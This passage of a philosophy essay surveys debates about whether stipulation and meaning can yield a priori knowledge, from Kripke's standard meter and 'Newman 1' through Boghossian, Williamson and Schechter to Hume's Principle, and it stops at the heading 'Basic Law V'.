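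This makes sense if "one meter" is what Kripke calls a rigid designator, a term that stands for the same thing whichever possible situation we use it to describe. Suppose the stick was 39.37 inches long. Then "one meter" stands for 39.37 inches even when we describe a situation in which somebody had heated the stick until it was 39.4 inches long. "The length of S at t₀" is not rigid, because it stands for 39.4 inches when we describe that situation. So the man uses this description to fix the reference of "one meter" without making the two phrases synonymous. "Lupina", by contrast, is a synonym for "female wolf", and in every possible situation all female wolves are lupinas.

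Kripke then says the man knows a priori that S is one meter long at t₀, "automatically, without further investigation", because he used the stick to fix the reference of "one meter". Yet this truth is contingent, meaning it could have been false. Many philosophers had assumed that no truth could be both contingent and a priori, because if a truth depends on how the world happens to be, it is hard to see how anyone could know it without looking. Kripke doesn't call this truth analytic, but only because he reserves that word for truths that are necessary as well as a priori.

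If Kripke is right, the man has learned something about a physical object by deciding how to use a phrase.

### What the man knows about the stick

Salmon thinks Kripke attributes too much knowledge to the man. The decision made "one meter" stand for a length that the stick already had. The man therefore knows automatically that "S is one meter long at t₀" is true as he uses it, and that "one meter" names the stick's length, whatever that length is. But Salmon denies that the man automatically knows, of that length, that the stick is exactly or even roughly that long, since people find out how long a stick is by looking at it.

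Suppose the man has never seen the stick, and a friend asks him whether it would fit in her suitcase. He replies that it is one meter long. She asks how long that is, and he can only say that it is as long as the stick. If he had seen the stick, he could show her the length with his hands, but then he would be relying on his eyesight as well as his definition.

Salmon distinguishes pure semantics from applied semantics. It is a fact of pure semantics that "the inventor of bifocals" refers to the inventor of bifocals. It is a fact of applied semantics that the phrase refers to Benjamin Franklin, because this depends partly on who invented bifocals. Salmon proposes to call a true sentence analytic if its truth follows from pure semantics alone. By this standard, "S is one meter long at t₀" is analytic, since its truth follows from the rule for using "one meter". But nobody can know without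 experience that the stick is that long. So an analytic sentence in this sense may express something that is neither necessary nor a priori.

This notion of analyticity is weaker than the metaphysical one. Salmon believes that even "All married men are married" describes a very unexciting fact about the world and is true partly because of that fact. He also reports that Kripke has since modified his view of what we know in cases like the stick.

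### Newman 1

Donnellan raised a parallel objection about names, using an example adapted from the philosopher David Kaplan. People in the 1970s stipulate that "Newman 1" names the first child born in the twenty-first century, if there is one. Just after the century begins, its first child is born, and his parents call him John. Donnellan thought it would be "outrageous" to say that people had known, some twenty-five years before John's birth, that he would be the first child of the century.

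Donnellan also imagined inhabitants of Neptune watching Le Verrier name their planet before anyone on Earth had seen it. They call it "Enutpen", and Donnellan thought they would be wrong to conclude that Le Verrier now knew that Enutpen was disturbing Uranus. He relied on a rough test for knowledge about an object itself, which philosophers call "de re" knowledge. If somebody has such knowledge, other people who know the relevant facts should be able to report it using their own name for the object.

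In *Semantic Stipulation and Knowledge De Re*, Tillman and Spencer imagine rushing into the Department of Homeland Security to announce that they know exactly where Osama bin Laden is. He is at L, where "L" is a name they have introduced for his location. Nobody could have used this information to find him.

The philosopher Robin Jeshion replied that Donnellan's test has exceptions, as Donnellan himself admitted. In the standard example, a fictional story, the Babylonians see Venus in the evening and in the morning without realising that it is the same object. We can call the evening star "Hesperus" and the morning star "Phosphorus". The Babylonians know that Hesperus is the first to appear in the evening sky, so it is correct to say that they know this about Phosphorus. They would not put it that way, because people can think of one object in two different ways. Jeshion suggests that someone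 who introduces the name "Newman 1" could likewise know something about John, even if it sounds wrong to report it using the name "John".

Jeshion may be right that Donnellan's test does not settle the matter. But the Babylonians in the story had seen Venus, whereas the people who introduced "Newman 1" could think of the child only as whoever would be born first. Even if they had a thought about John, their only reason for believing it was that the first child born would be the first child born, which would not have helped them tell him apart from other newborns.

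Rufino thinks that Kripke and Donnellan were both wrong to treat the stick and the planet alike. He compares a stipulation to an employer saying "You are fired", which makes itself true if the employer has the authority. Someone with the right authority can likewise make a stick one meter long, because people can set a standard of measurement by speaking, but nobody can stipulate an astronomical fact.

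This explains well how the stick became the standard. But unlike firing an employee, which ends his job, making a stick the standard doesn't change its length. The man who sets the standard can know without looking that he has set it, yet not know whether the stick will fit in his friend's suitcase.

### Removing the quotation marks

There is a simple way to get from a fact about words to a fact about the world:

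1. "Snow is white" is true.
2. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.
3. So snow is white.

Philosophers call this step disquotation, because the conclusion drops the quotation marks. Hale and Wright rely on it to explain how a stipulation could lead to a priori knowledge. They think that if a speaker fully understands S(f), and knows that it is true because she has stipulated it, nothing can prevent her from concluding what it says. They also require that she be able to make the sentence true by stipulating it, and that her stipulation explain the meaning of f.

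In a review of Gillian Russell's book *Truth in Virtue of Meaning*, García-Carpintero (2012), in *Vindicating Analyticity*, describes a similar argument of hers. It starts from what determines which things a word applies to:

1. "Bachelor" applies only to males.
2. "Bachelor" applies to all bachelors and to nothing else.
3. So all bachelors are males.

The conclusion is about bachelors, although both premises are about a word. One might object that people learn the first premise from experience, by listening to other speakers. Russell replies that she could use the same argument in a private version of English, where she decides what "bachelor" means.

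The man with the stick can construct an argument of the same form:

1. "One meter" names whatever length S has at t₀.
2. "One meter" names one meter.
3. So S is one meter long at t₀.

This argument is valid, and he laid down the first premise himself. Salmon's remark about Kaplan's example suggests that the second premise can be doubted, even though it looks trivial. It is a fact of pure semantics that "Newman 1" names the first child born in the century, but it is a fact of applied semantics that it names Newman 1, that very person, because this depends on who is born first. Similarly, the second premise about the stick is that "one meter" names a particular length, and this depends on how long the stick is.

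The man knows that the sentence "'One meter' names one meter" is true in his language. But to infer from this what the sentence says about a length, he would have to remove the outer quotation marks, and the dispute is over whether he is entitled to do that.

The argument about bachelors does not have this problem if "bachelor" is short for "unmarried man". Salmon says of a similar case that if "husband" means "married man", then the fact that "husband" applies only to husbands is the same as the fact that it applies only to married men. This fact is purely semantic, and a person can know it without finding any husbands.

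The disagreement about the stick depends largely on what "one meter" contributes to a proposition. If it contributes only a length, as Salmon thinks, the sentence expresses something substantial about the stick, and the man has to look at the stick before he knows it. If it contributes a description, such as "the length that S actually has at t₀", he understands the sentence perfectly but knows only that the stick has the length it actually has. On Jeshion's account, the man thinks of the length through the description. That would let him have a thought about the length itself, but his reason for believing it would still be the trivial one.

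### Fixing a meaning and explaining it

Hale and Wright call a similar difficulty for implicit definition "the understanding problem". If one man committed the London murders, the policeman's stipulation gives "Jack the Ripper" a referent, but the policeman is no nearer to knowing who that man is. He needs to be able to identify the Ripper in some other way, for example as "the fifth from the left in that line-up" or as the Prince of Wales.

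A speaker could be in the same position with a word whose meaning is fixed by description. Suppose a teacher writes a common noun on a card, seals it in an envelope, and declares that "glim" means the same as the word on the card. She then tells her pupils, truthfully, that "All glims are animals" is true. They know that "glim" has a meaning and that the sentence is true, but they don't know what the sentence says, because the word on the card could be "cat" or "fish".

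The same would happen if a speaker learned from an implicit definition only that f has the one meaning that makes S(f) true. She could know this and still not understand f. To identify the meaning, she would need another expression, g, that already had it. But Hale and Wright point out that she could then have used S(g) to express the same proposition. She would presumably have had to know that S(g) was true before recognising g as the right translation of f. So her knowledge would not have come from stipulating S(f).

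This is why they think a good implicit definition has to teach people how to use the word, rather than help them translate it. Someone who learns the introduction and elimination rules for "and" can tell what it would take for any sentence of the form "A and B" to be true, if she understands its parts. She doesn't need anyone to reveal what the word means, as the pupils with the envelope do.

Hale and Wright also think that accepting the stipulated sentences is part of the use she has learned. Someone who takes part in a good stipulation can therefore understand the sentences and recognise that they are true, because people have stipulated that they are. This convincingly explains how a definition of "and" could close the gap that Donnellan and Salmon describe. However, it applies only to definitions without the faults that Hale and Wright list, such as inconsistency. They also agree with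 Quine that stipulation can't be the source of all a priori knowledge. Even if it explained how people know the axioms of a theory, it would not explain how they recognise what follows from them.

### Does convention affect only the sentence?

Boghossian and others argue that a convention can determine which proposition a sentence expresses but not whether that proposition is true. In *The Conventional and the Analytic*, García-Carpintero and Pérez Otero (2009) think this argument wrongly assumes that only two kinds of thing can be true: strings of words, which depend on conventions for their meaning, and propositions, which exist independently of language. They suggest that a string of words taken together with its meaning can also be true. They call this combination a "T-proposition", after Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, and its identity depends partly on the conventions that connect its words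 to the world.

They illustrate this with the word "flurg", which Boghossian used for a property of elliptic curves but which here simply means "green square". Compare these sentences:

1. A thing is a flurg if and only if it is a green square.
2. A thing is a green square if and only if it is a green square.

Both sentences describe the same state of affairs, but only the second is true because of its logical form. Someone who has picked up the word "flurg" from other people without learning its definition could accept the second sentence and hesitate over the first. García-Carpintero and Pérez Otero think that anyone who properly understands the first sentence also learns that its speakers treat green squares as a kind that deserves its own noun. The speakers decided to do this, and nothing about green squares forced them to, so this part of what the sentence conveys comes from convention.

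One objection is that every truth depends on convention in some way. For example, "There are flurgs in the Louvre" would not be true if "flurg" meant "unicorn". García-Carpintero and Pérez Otero reply that once we take necessary truths for granted, the conventions governing "flurg" are enough to guarantee the earlier sentence about flurgs, but not that there are any in the Louvre.

They think this defence would cover "Bob is Robert", if people have adopted "Bob" as a nickname for Robert, but not "water". People can choose which sound to use for water, but the liquid in rivers and lakes is a natural kind that stands out whatever they call it. García-Carpintero adds that we should expect many communities to have a word for it, but few to have one for green squares. He thinks that, at least at first sight, logic and mathematics are more like "water" than "flurg".

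The defence shows that some truths can sensibly be called conventional. But it offers little to someone who hopes to learn about the world by making declarations, because the information that convention adds is about speakers and what they find worth naming. García-Carpintero and Pérez Otero acknowledge that the truth of the first sentence also depends on the logical fact that the second describes, and that a speaker needs to know this fact to be justified in believing the first. She then knows nothing about green squares except that they are green squares.

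### When understanding comes with the definition

When a speaker introduces a word as an abbreviation, such as "lupina" for "female wolf", she can move from knowing that the sentence "Lupinas are female wolves" is true to knowing the proposition it expresses, because she already understands the phrase she is abbreviating. But that proposition is trivial, since she already knew that female wolves are female wolves.

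When a speaker uses a description to fix the reference of a name or a unit, she needs some further acquaintance with the subject. For the stick, this means seeing or measuring it, but the example of π shows that acquaintance need not involve the senses. Kripke thinks "π" names a number and is not short for "the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter". This ratio could not have been different, so the sentence that introduces the name is a necessary truth. Salmon nevertheless distinguishes knowing that this sentence is true from knowing, of the number π, that it is the ratio. He leaves open whether anyone can know the second.

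A pupil who has just learned that π is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter cannot tell from that definition alone whether π is greater than 3. She can find out by imagining a regular hexagon inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. The hexagon's perimeter is three times the diameter, and the circumference is longer than the perimeter, so π is greater than 3. She has learned this a priori, but from geometry rather than from the decision to call the ratio "π".

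Logical words such as "and" are better candidates for knowledge by definition. The learner has no stick to inspect and doesn't need another word that means the same. If Hale and Wright are right, once she has learned the rules she understands "If A and B, then A" and can use disquotation without further acquaintance with the subject. But disquotation only lets her move from knowing that a sentence is true to knowing the fact it states, and she still needs a reason to think the sentence is true. Frege understood his axiom about classes well enough to build a theory of arithmetic on it, even though the axiom was contradictory.

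## Can understanding a sentence be enough to justify believing it?

Someone who learns that it is raining and cold can conclude that it is raining, and she seems to need only her understanding of "and" to do so. Inferences like this make the best case for knowledge through meaning. In *Analyticity* (1997), Boghossian agrees with Quine that no sentence is true because of its meaning alone, but argues that facts about meaning can still justify belief in the basic laws of logic.

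Let C be a logical word such as "and", and let A be a rule that helps to give C its meaning, such as the rule that lets us infer P from "P and Q". A rule is valid if it can never lead from truths to a falsehood. Boghossian's argument is:

1. If C is to mean what it does, A has to be valid, because C means whatever makes A valid.
2. C means what it does.
3. So A is valid.

If this works, someone who knows what "and" means, and how it came to mean that, can know that the rule is valid. She needs no observations or special faculty for perceiving logical facts. On Boghossian's view, her use of "and" settles what the word stands for but doesn't make the rule valid, much as the man in Paris settled what "one meter" stands for without changing the length of his stick.

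Boghossian, following the historian of philosophy Alberto Coffa, traces the idea behind premise 1 to a crisis in geometry. Philosophers had assumed that people first grasp what "distance" means and then see by intuition that Euclid's axioms are true of it. Then mathematicians developed geometries that contradict Euclid's. If the rival geometers were all talking about the same thing, intuition had misled people for a very long time. If they meant different things by "distance", philosophers had to explain how their understanding of the word differed, and the only helpful explanation was that they accepted different axioms. Applied to logic, this suggests that a person grasps "not" by accepting certain sentences and inferences that contain it. Since nobody can define "not" in simpler terms, it is hard to see how else she could grasp it.

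### Nobody could have declared logic true

Quine argued in "Truth by Convention" that logic can't have started with people declaring its rules valid, though that is the most obvious way to accept a rule. There are infinitely many sentences of the form "P and Q", so nobody could stipulate one by one what each of them implies. A speaker would need a general convention, such as "For all P and Q, if 'P and Q' is true, then P is true". She can't state this without "all", "and" and "if", which are among the words she is trying to define.

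Applying the convention also requires logic. To infer "It is raining" from "It is raining and it is cold", she has to reason that the convention covers all sentences of a certain form, that this sentence has that form, and therefore that the convention covers it. If she needs a second convention to permit this reasoning, she will have to apply that one too, and so on without end.

Boghossian accepts that this rules out explicit stipulation, but replies that people can follow a rule without stating it. A child who hears that there will be cake and ice cream expects cake, though she has never heard of a rule for "and". Some fact about how she uses the word makes it true that she follows the rule.

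This reply avoids the regress, but it gives up the positivists' explanation of how a speaker knows logic, which was that she knows what she has decided. A child who has learned to use "and" as others do hasn't decided anything, and she may not know which of her habits give the word its meaning.

Quine doubted that anything distinguishes those habits. English speakers assent to "People sometimes sleep" as readily as to "If it is raining and cold, then it is raining", and their behaviour doesn't seem to show that only one of these sentences defines its words. Boghossian admits that he has no complete account of the difference, but he argues that there must be a difference. If "and" gets its meaning from some of the inferences people make with it, and nothing settles which, then nothing settles what "and" means. This is a strong reply to philosophers who reject analyticity but think that words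 have definite meanings, though it doesn't help the child find out which of her inferences give words their meaning.

Boghossian doesn't think ordinary speakers have to know how "and" gets its meaning before they can rely on the rule for using it. He borrows the philosopher Tyler Burge's distinction between justification, in a narrow sense that requires a person to have access to her reasons, and entitlement, which is a right to rely on something even if she couldn't explain why. People are entitled to trust their eyes without knowing any theory of vision. Similarly, the facts about how "and" gets its meaning entitle ordinary speakers to use the rule. A philosopher who also knows those facts can work through the three-line argument and gain a justification.

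### Arguing in a circle

The last step of the argument uses modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "If P, then Q". This causes no special trouble when C is "and". But when C is "if" and A is modus ponens, the argument relies on the rule it is meant to show valid.

Boghossian appeals to Michael Dummett, who thought that a circle of this kind can be harmless. The conclusion isn't one of the premises, although one step uses the rule that the conclusion is about. Such an argument wouldn't persuade anyone who seriously doubted modus ponens, but Dummett thought it could still satisfy a philosopher who already reasons this way and wants to understand why she is entitled to.

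However, a rule can't be justified merely because it supports itself. Someone who reasoned with "tonk" could infer from any truth that the rules for "tonk" are valid. If this circular reasoning is ever harmless, it must be because the reasoner is already entitled to the rule before she uses it to defend itself.

### The auction

Ebert (2005), in *Transmission of warrant-failure and the notion of epistemic analyticity*, raises a different objection, which is easier to see in an example that has nothing to do with logic. A passer-by looks into a hall, sees a woman raise a numbered paddle, and reasons:

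1. That woman has just bid for a vase.
2. Nobody can bid unless an auction is taking place.
3. So an auction is taking place.

He can't learn from this argument that an auction is taking place, even though the argument is valid and he may be right about everything. The raised paddle gives him a reason to think she has bid only if he already has reason to think there is an auction. Otherwise, for all he knows, she could just as well be an actor rehearsing a scene.

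If the woman had instead telephoned to tell him that she had just bid for a vase, he could have learned it in this way. Whether the argument gives someone a new warrant for its conclusion depends on how he came to be warranted in believing the premises. When warrant for a premise already requires warrant for the conclusion, philosophers say the argument fails to transmit warrant.

This problem is separate from circularity. The passer-by isn't using a rule to defend that same rule, because his conclusion is about an auction, not a rule. Boghossian's argument about "and" isn't circular in that way either, since none of its steps uses the rule for "and". But Ebert thinks it still fails to transmit warrant.

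Like Donnellan with his Mandarin sentence, Ebert points out that someone could accept both premises on a friend's word and conclude that the rule is valid without knowing what the rule is. To know the law of logic itself, she has to be able to remove the quotation marks, which requires understanding the rule. But Boghossian also holds that understanding such a rule is enough to justify accepting it. Ebert therefore concludes that she must already have a warrant for the conclusion by the time she can take the final step.

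A defender could reply that understanding only makes a warrant available to a thinker, who doesn't have it until she goes through the argument. Ebert answers that understanding would then no longer be enough for justification, and the point of calling the rule analytic was that understanding would be enough.

Ebert's objection seems to show that the argument is superfluous more than that it begs the question. If understanding the rule already justifies a person in accepting it, she does not need the argument. If it does not, Boghossian needs to explain what else justifies her.

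### Does "and" mean anything?

The premise that "and" means what it does is less trivial than it looks because, as Boghossian himself points out, we can be sure only that if "and" has a meaning, it means *and*. Frege could have said with equal confidence that his term for classes meant what it did.

Kathrin Glüer and Laurence BonJour think this makes the argument useless. They argue that if "and" has a meaning only because something makes its rules valid, nobody can be justified in believing that it means what it does without first being justified in accepting those rules. BonJour imagines someone defining the symbol "@" by stipulating that "40@8=5" is true. A reader who didn't already know that 40 divided by 8 is 5 would have no reason to take "@" to mean division.

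Boghossian replies that people ordinarily know what they mean without investigating it, and that his critics have given no reason to think this changes when a word gets its meaning from implicit definition. Baker, in *Boghossian's Implicit Definition Template*, finds this reply unsatisfying. On Boghossian's account, a word has a meaning only if certain conditions hold, and those conditions can fail without the speaker noticing, so there is reason to ask how she knows that they hold.

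Boghossian had offered an answer for the most basic logical words. A sceptic who claims that "not" has no meaning has to use "not", or some equivalent, to state the claim. If "not" had no meaning, the sceptic wouldn't have claimed anything. Introducing a new word for negation wouldn't help, because the sceptic would need some of the old logical words to explain the new word's rules and to add that it has no other rules. Boghossian concludes that nobody can coherently doubt that these words have meanings.

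This argument would not have helped Frege, because people could call his axiom contradictory without using his term for classes. Baker doubts that the argument shows enough even for "not". Our inability to state a doubt may only reflect the limits of our vocabulary. Even if every statement of the doubt defeats itself, it doesn't follow that we are entitled to believe the opposite.

Baker prefers to say that a thinker may assume that her words have meanings without proving it. He develops Crispin Wright's suggestion, which draws on a comparison with perception. People know that illusions are possible, but they may trust their eyes unless they have a special reason not to. Similarly, if a word seems to have a meaning, a speaker may presume that it does. The presumption is especially reasonable if she needs the word to inquire into anything at all and its rules meet sensible standards for avoiding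 unnecessary risk.

So Baker thinks BonJour and Glüer go too far, because a person can be justified in believing that "and" means what it does without first having reasons to believe that its rule is valid. But he argues that Boghossian's argument fails to transmit warrant. That "and" seems to have a meaning isn't enough by itself to show that it has one. It justifies her belief only because she is entitled to trust that the conditions for "and" to have a meaning are met, and one of those conditions is that the rule is valid. In effect, she has been trusting the conclusion from the beginning, as the passer-by was when he took the raised paddle for a bid.

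If Baker is right, she may still be warranted in relying on the rule. But she has this warrant because she is entitled to trust the rule, and she had it before she began the argument.

### Blind but blameless

By 2003, Boghossian no longer thought this kind of argument could be the fundamental explanation of why people are entitled to use basic logic. Such an argument relies on logical reasoning, so it can't explain why people are entitled to reason logically. He also doubted premise 1, since he now distinguished having to hold a sentence true from the sentence being true.

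Boghossian therefore looked for a way understanding could entitle someone to make an inference without giving her premises to argue from. On his new account, being willing to reason by modus ponens is part of having the concept *if*. Someone who was never willing to infer Q from P and "If P, then Q" couldn't have the thought "If P, then Q". So it seems that nobody can fairly blame a thinker for drawing the inference. Boghossian calls such an inference "blind" because the thinker has no positive reason to think it reliable.

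Dogramaci's *Apriority* discusses a puzzle from Lewis Carroll that suggests some inferences have to be blind. Suppose that a person who believes P and "If P, then Q" must also know that modus ponens is valid before she may conclude Q. She then learns that if P and "If P, then Q" are both true, Q is true. But to get from this to Q, she has to use modus ponens again, so the extra knowledge hasn't brought her any closer to the conclusion.

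Boghossian doesn't think reliability alone makes an inference responsible either. Suppose someone has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to suspect that she has it. Her beliefs about distant events are nearly always true, but it seems irresponsible of her to hold them.

He also has to explain why people who use "tonk", "boche" or "flurg" aren't blameless, since those words come with certain inferences too. His answer builds on his advice to use the conditional form of a declaration whenever one is available. He counts a concept as defective if the thinker could have used a conditional version of it instead, even if its rules happen never to lead from truth to falsehood. Since *if* has no conditional version, he concludes that it is not defective and that anyone who has the concept is entitled to reason by modus ponens.

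However, Wright (2023) points out in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori* that a person can be blameless in believing something without having a reason to believe it. A good inference should pass the support she has for her premises on to its conclusion, and showing that she has done nothing irresponsible doesn't show that her inference does this. Wright also mentions a story from the Stoic Chrysippus, in which a dog chasing its prey comes to a place where three paths meet, sniffs at two of them, and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog seems to have reasoned well, and it would be surprising if it did so because it had the concept *or*.

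Dogramaci finds another gap in Boghossian's argument, which is that people who understand "if" sometimes make mistakes with it. Someone who knows that if it has rained, the street is wet, and who sees that the street is wet, may conclude that it has rained, although somebody could have washed the street. She still understands "if", so understanding the word didn't require her to reason correctly on that occasion. If she had used modus ponens instead, she wouldn't have needed that inference to understand "if" either. At most, then, Boghossian has shown that she is blameless for having the ability to reason by modus ponens, not for each use of it. Dogramaci compares this to issuing a hunting licence because there are too many animals. This reason may justify killing some of them, but it doesn't justify killing another once the herd is small enough.

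Joshua Schechter and David Enoch suggest that modus ponens is justified because people are obliged to try to understand the world and can't do so without thoughts that involve *if*. In their account, the only role of meaning is to explain why people who need such thoughts must also be willing to use the rule.

### Peter, Stephen and the vixens

Timothy Williamson rejects Boghossian's assumption that understanding certain words requires accepting certain sentences or inferences. His best-known example, from *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), is "Every vixen is a vixen".

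Peter thinks that "Every F is G" implies that there is at least one F. He also believes an internet conspiracy theory that there have never been any foxes, so he thinks "Every vixen is a vixen" is false. Stephen is worried about vagueness, because he thinks that as foxes evolved, it was neither true nor false that some borderline creatures were vixens. In his logic, "If it is a vixen, then it is a vixen" isn't true of such a creature, so he won't accept that every vixen is a vixen.

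Both men learned English in the usual way, and they can discuss foxes with their neighbours. They can explain why they reject the sentence, and they can follow the arguments of people who accept it. Williamson thinks their logical theories are wrong but sees no reason to say they fail to understand "every" or "vixen".

Even modus ponens has had an expert critic, the philosopher Vann McGee. Before the American presidential election of 1980, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People had good reason to believe both of these:

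1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.

It follows by modus ponens that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But people had good reason to think that if Reagan didn't win, Carter would. McGee concluded that modus ponens sometimes fails. Many philosophers disagree with him, but it would be strange to reply that he doesn't know what "if" means.

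According to Wright, Boghossian answers Williamson by weakening the link between understanding and acceptance. On this view, understanding a word requires only a basic disposition to accept the relevant sentences, and other considerations can override that disposition. A glass wrapped in thick padding is still fragile, even though it won't break if dropped. Likewise, Peter may still be disposed to accept "Every vixen is a vixen", even though his theory prevents him from accepting it.

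Wright thinks even this concedes more to Williamson than necessary. He holds that understanding a concept means knowing how to use it properly, and that someone can know this without being at all disposed to use it that way. A person can understand "boche", for example, and refuse to say it. But anyone who takes part in a shared language should follow its rules unless she has a reason not to, so following them is not irresponsible. Wright thinks this protects Boghossian's account from Williamson's examples, but adds that a satisfying account of basic logic would have to show more than that people are not being irresponsible.

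The examples also raise a difficulty that neither reply removes. If Peter understands "Every vixen is a vixen" as well as his neighbours do and still rejects it, it is hard to see how their understanding alone could justify them in accepting it.

### Red and green

About twenty years after *Analyticity*, Boghossian also abandoned his account of blameless inference, because people can't generally tell by reflection which of their dispositions are part of having a concept. On that account, their justification would depend on facts hidden from them, and he thinks justification can't depend on such facts.

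The alternative is that understanding is separate from the disposition to accept a sentence, but gives a person a basis for accepting it. Boghossian finds it hard to see how this would work. If someone believes that the cat is on the mat because she sees it there, her experience presents the world as being a certain way. Her understanding of a sentence doesn't seem to present anything. He thinks we understand only one case reasonably well, in which she infers the sentence from an explicit definition. But that inference, as with "lupina", depends on logic that she already has to know.

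Boghossian also raises Peter's problem for this account, using another of Williamson's examples, "Anyone who knows something believes it". Most people who understand this sentence accept it, but some experts on knowledge reject it. They may be thinking of a nervous pupil who gives the right date in an exam while believing she is only guessing. Since both groups understand the sentence, he asks how understanding it could justify only those who accept it.

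Other a priori truths seem to Boghossian to be beyond either account. We know without investigation, for example, that nothing can be red and green all over at the same time. Someone could have the concept *red* without the concept *green*, or the reverse, so neither concept can contain the information that red excludes green. Having both concepts is just having each of them, so Boghossian concludes that we must be relying on something besides our understanding of the two words. A person who has both concepts may be able to compare the colours and see that they exclude each other, but then her justification comes from the comparison.

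Boghossian now thinks what is missing may be intuition, a state in which something simply seems true to a person when she thinks about it. This is striking because he had been one of the sharper critics of intuition, and philosophers originally turned to meaning to avoid relying on it.

Williamson appeals to imagination instead. In his example, Norman has learned to recognise red things and crimson things separately. When asked whether all crimson things are red, Norman pictures something crimson and sees that it is red. Williamson argues that if Norman had learned to recognise recent volumes of the reference book *Who's Who*, he could find out in much the same way that they are all red. Philosophers call the first truth a priori and the second empirical, so Williamson concludes that the distinction doesn't mark any deep difference in how people know things.

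Wright replies with a better example of what imagination can do. Norman pictures a square, turns it through 45 degrees, sees that it is a diamond and concludes that all squares are diamonds. He would need evidence that the publisher always uses the same colour to infer the colour of every recent volume of *Who's Who* from one volume, but he doesn't need to survey squares to know that he could turn any of them in the same way. Wright seems right about this difference, but he admits that it is very hard to explain how one imagined square can justify a conclusion about all squares. The explanation can't be that Norman understands the words "square" and "diamond" if the visual exercise is what convinces him.

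Some philosophers still think that understanding a sentence can justify believing it. In *From Metasemantics to Analyticity*, Soysal first asks what determines which concept a word expresses. She argues that something outside the speaker can help to determine this only if the speaker is disposed to treat it as relevant. For example, if chemists found that the liquid in a certain lake was a different substance from other water, many people would stop calling it "water," so they treat its composition as relevant. But someone who stipulates a meaning for a new word, "raimex," doesn't treat any outside discovery as relevant to what she means. If she still expresses a concept, something else must determine which one. Soysal argues that whatever does so also puts her in a position to know that certain sentences are true. She thinks this holds for stipulations and for the first principles of mathematics,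 and she calls such sentences analytic relative to what determines the concept.

This would explain why a speaker may so easily know that her own definitions are true. If the facts that determine the concept are available to her, it would also avoid Boghossian's puzzle about how a person could know which sentences have a special status. But the principle applies only if the speaker expresses a concept. Frege did not need outside discoveries to know what he meant by his term for classes, but his axiom was false, so he could not have known it to be true.

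Lavers's *Mathematics is (mostly) Analytic* also defends a large role for analyticity and devotes a chapter to Boghossian's treatment of truth in virtue of meaning. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as revised on 1 June 2026, still concludes that nobody has shown that analyticity can explain a priori knowledge in quite the way philosophers had hoped. Boghossian's conclusion is similar. He still thinks some a priori justification comes from understanding, but finds it obscure how it does.

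### Why are our rules reliable?

An account of why people are blameless, or entitled to trust their rules, doesn't explain why those rules are good. Schechter (2010), in *The Reliability Challenge and the Epistemology of Logic*, asks why they are good, and divides the question in two by comparing it to vision. Physics and physiology explain how eyes work so that people mostly see what is there, and evolution explains how people came to have eyes that work so well.

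People reason with logical rules such as modus ponens, which are reliable because they can never lead from truths to a falsehood. This reliability is easy to explain, but it is much harder to explain how people came to have such rules instead of unreliable ones.

The philosopher David Lewis suggested that necessary truths need no such explanation, since anyone who believes a necessary truth is bound to be right. Schechter replies that if someone reliably believed very complicated mathematical truths but showed no other sign of mathematical ability, we would certainly want to know how she did it.

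Describing what caused people to adopt their rules is also not enough to explain why those rules are reliable. Suppose that the number of people who took the New York subway was prime on every day in March. We might be able to explain why each passenger travelled on each day. This would account for all the numbers, but it would not explain why they were always prime. Similarly, an explanation of why people use modus ponens might not explain why the rules they use are reliable.

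Defenders of knowledge through meaning can answer that the rules people follow give their logical words whatever meaning makes those rules reliable, so their reliability is no accident. Schechter takes the idea seriously but thinks it explains only part of what needs explaining. Some rules, such as those for "boche", give a word a meaning without being reliable. Many others don't seem to give a word any meaning. He imagines a version of "and" with one of its elimination rules restricted to sentences that contain a prime number of names or similar expressions. Nobody would know how to interpret such a word. Most of the rules people might have followed are faulty in one of these ways. So even if good rules always give words suitable meanings, we still need to explain why people follow good rules.

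Warren would deny that there is much to explain, because he thinks any basic rules people really follow are valid in their language. Schechter assumes that logic is objective in a sense that rules this out. He also thinks appealing to a faculty of intuition wouldn't help, since we would then have to ask how people came to have a reliable one.

Schechter thinks the most promising explanation of why people reason reliably is evolutionary. Our ancestors had to solve problems and make plans, and those who reasoned reliably had an advantage. This would most directly explain why people reason well about food and danger, but the rules of logic also hold for sentences of any length on any subject. Schechter suggests that people's wider reliability is a by-product, because natural selection favoured an efficient general ability to reason. If he is right, explaining why people reason with "and" and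 not with "tonk" takes biology as well as a theory of meaning, and nobody could work out the biological part just by understanding the words.

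## Have numbers or moral truths been made knowable in this way?

Few philosophers think that we can learn what exists or how to live from logic alone, but some hope that we can learn it from meanings or concepts. Hale and Wright think that a definition of "the number of" can give us knowledge of arithmetic, including that there are infinitely many numbers. In ethics, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014) argue in *The moral fixed points* that anyone who properly grasps the concept of wrongness can know that certain acts are wrong.

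### Numbers from pairing

A waiter who lays one knife beside each plate knows that there are as many knives as plates, even if he has not counted either. Frege used this example to explain what it is for two collections to have the same number. The idea behind it is now called Hume's Principle, because Frege credited it to David Hume:

The number of Fs = the number of Gs if and only if the Fs and the Gs pair off one to one.

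The right-hand side means that some relation links each F to exactly one G and each G to exactly one F. Second-order logic, which generalises about properties and relations as well as objects, can express this without mentioning numbers or using any other mathematical vocabulary. Hale and Wright therefore treat the principle as an implicit definition of "the number of".

Frege found a way to get the whole series of numbers from this principle:

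- 0 is the number of things that are not identical with themselves.
- 1 is the number of things that are identical with 0.
- 2 is the number of things that are identical with 0 or with 1.

Everything is identical with itself, so the collection of things that aren't is empty, and its number is 0. Exactly one thing is identical with 0, and an empty collection can't be paired off with one thing, so 0 and 1 are different numbers. That gives us two things to count, and their number is 2. Each new number adds another object to the collection, so the series never ends.

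In second-order logic, Hume's Principle implies the Dedekind–Peano axioms, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. They state, for example, that every number has a successor and that different numbers have different successors. So if people can know Hume's Principle by definition, and can know the logic in some other way, they can know elementary arithmetic without observing anything.

This is a lot to get from a sentence that seems only to explain when two numbers are the same. Hume's Principle can be true only if there are infinitely many objects. In a universe of just three objects, for example, a collection can have zero, one, two or three members, so the principle requires four different numbers, but there are only three objects to serve as numbers. Every finite universe has the same problem. It isn't obvious how a decision about the phrase "the number of" could assure anyone that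 there are infinitely many objects.

### Basic Law V

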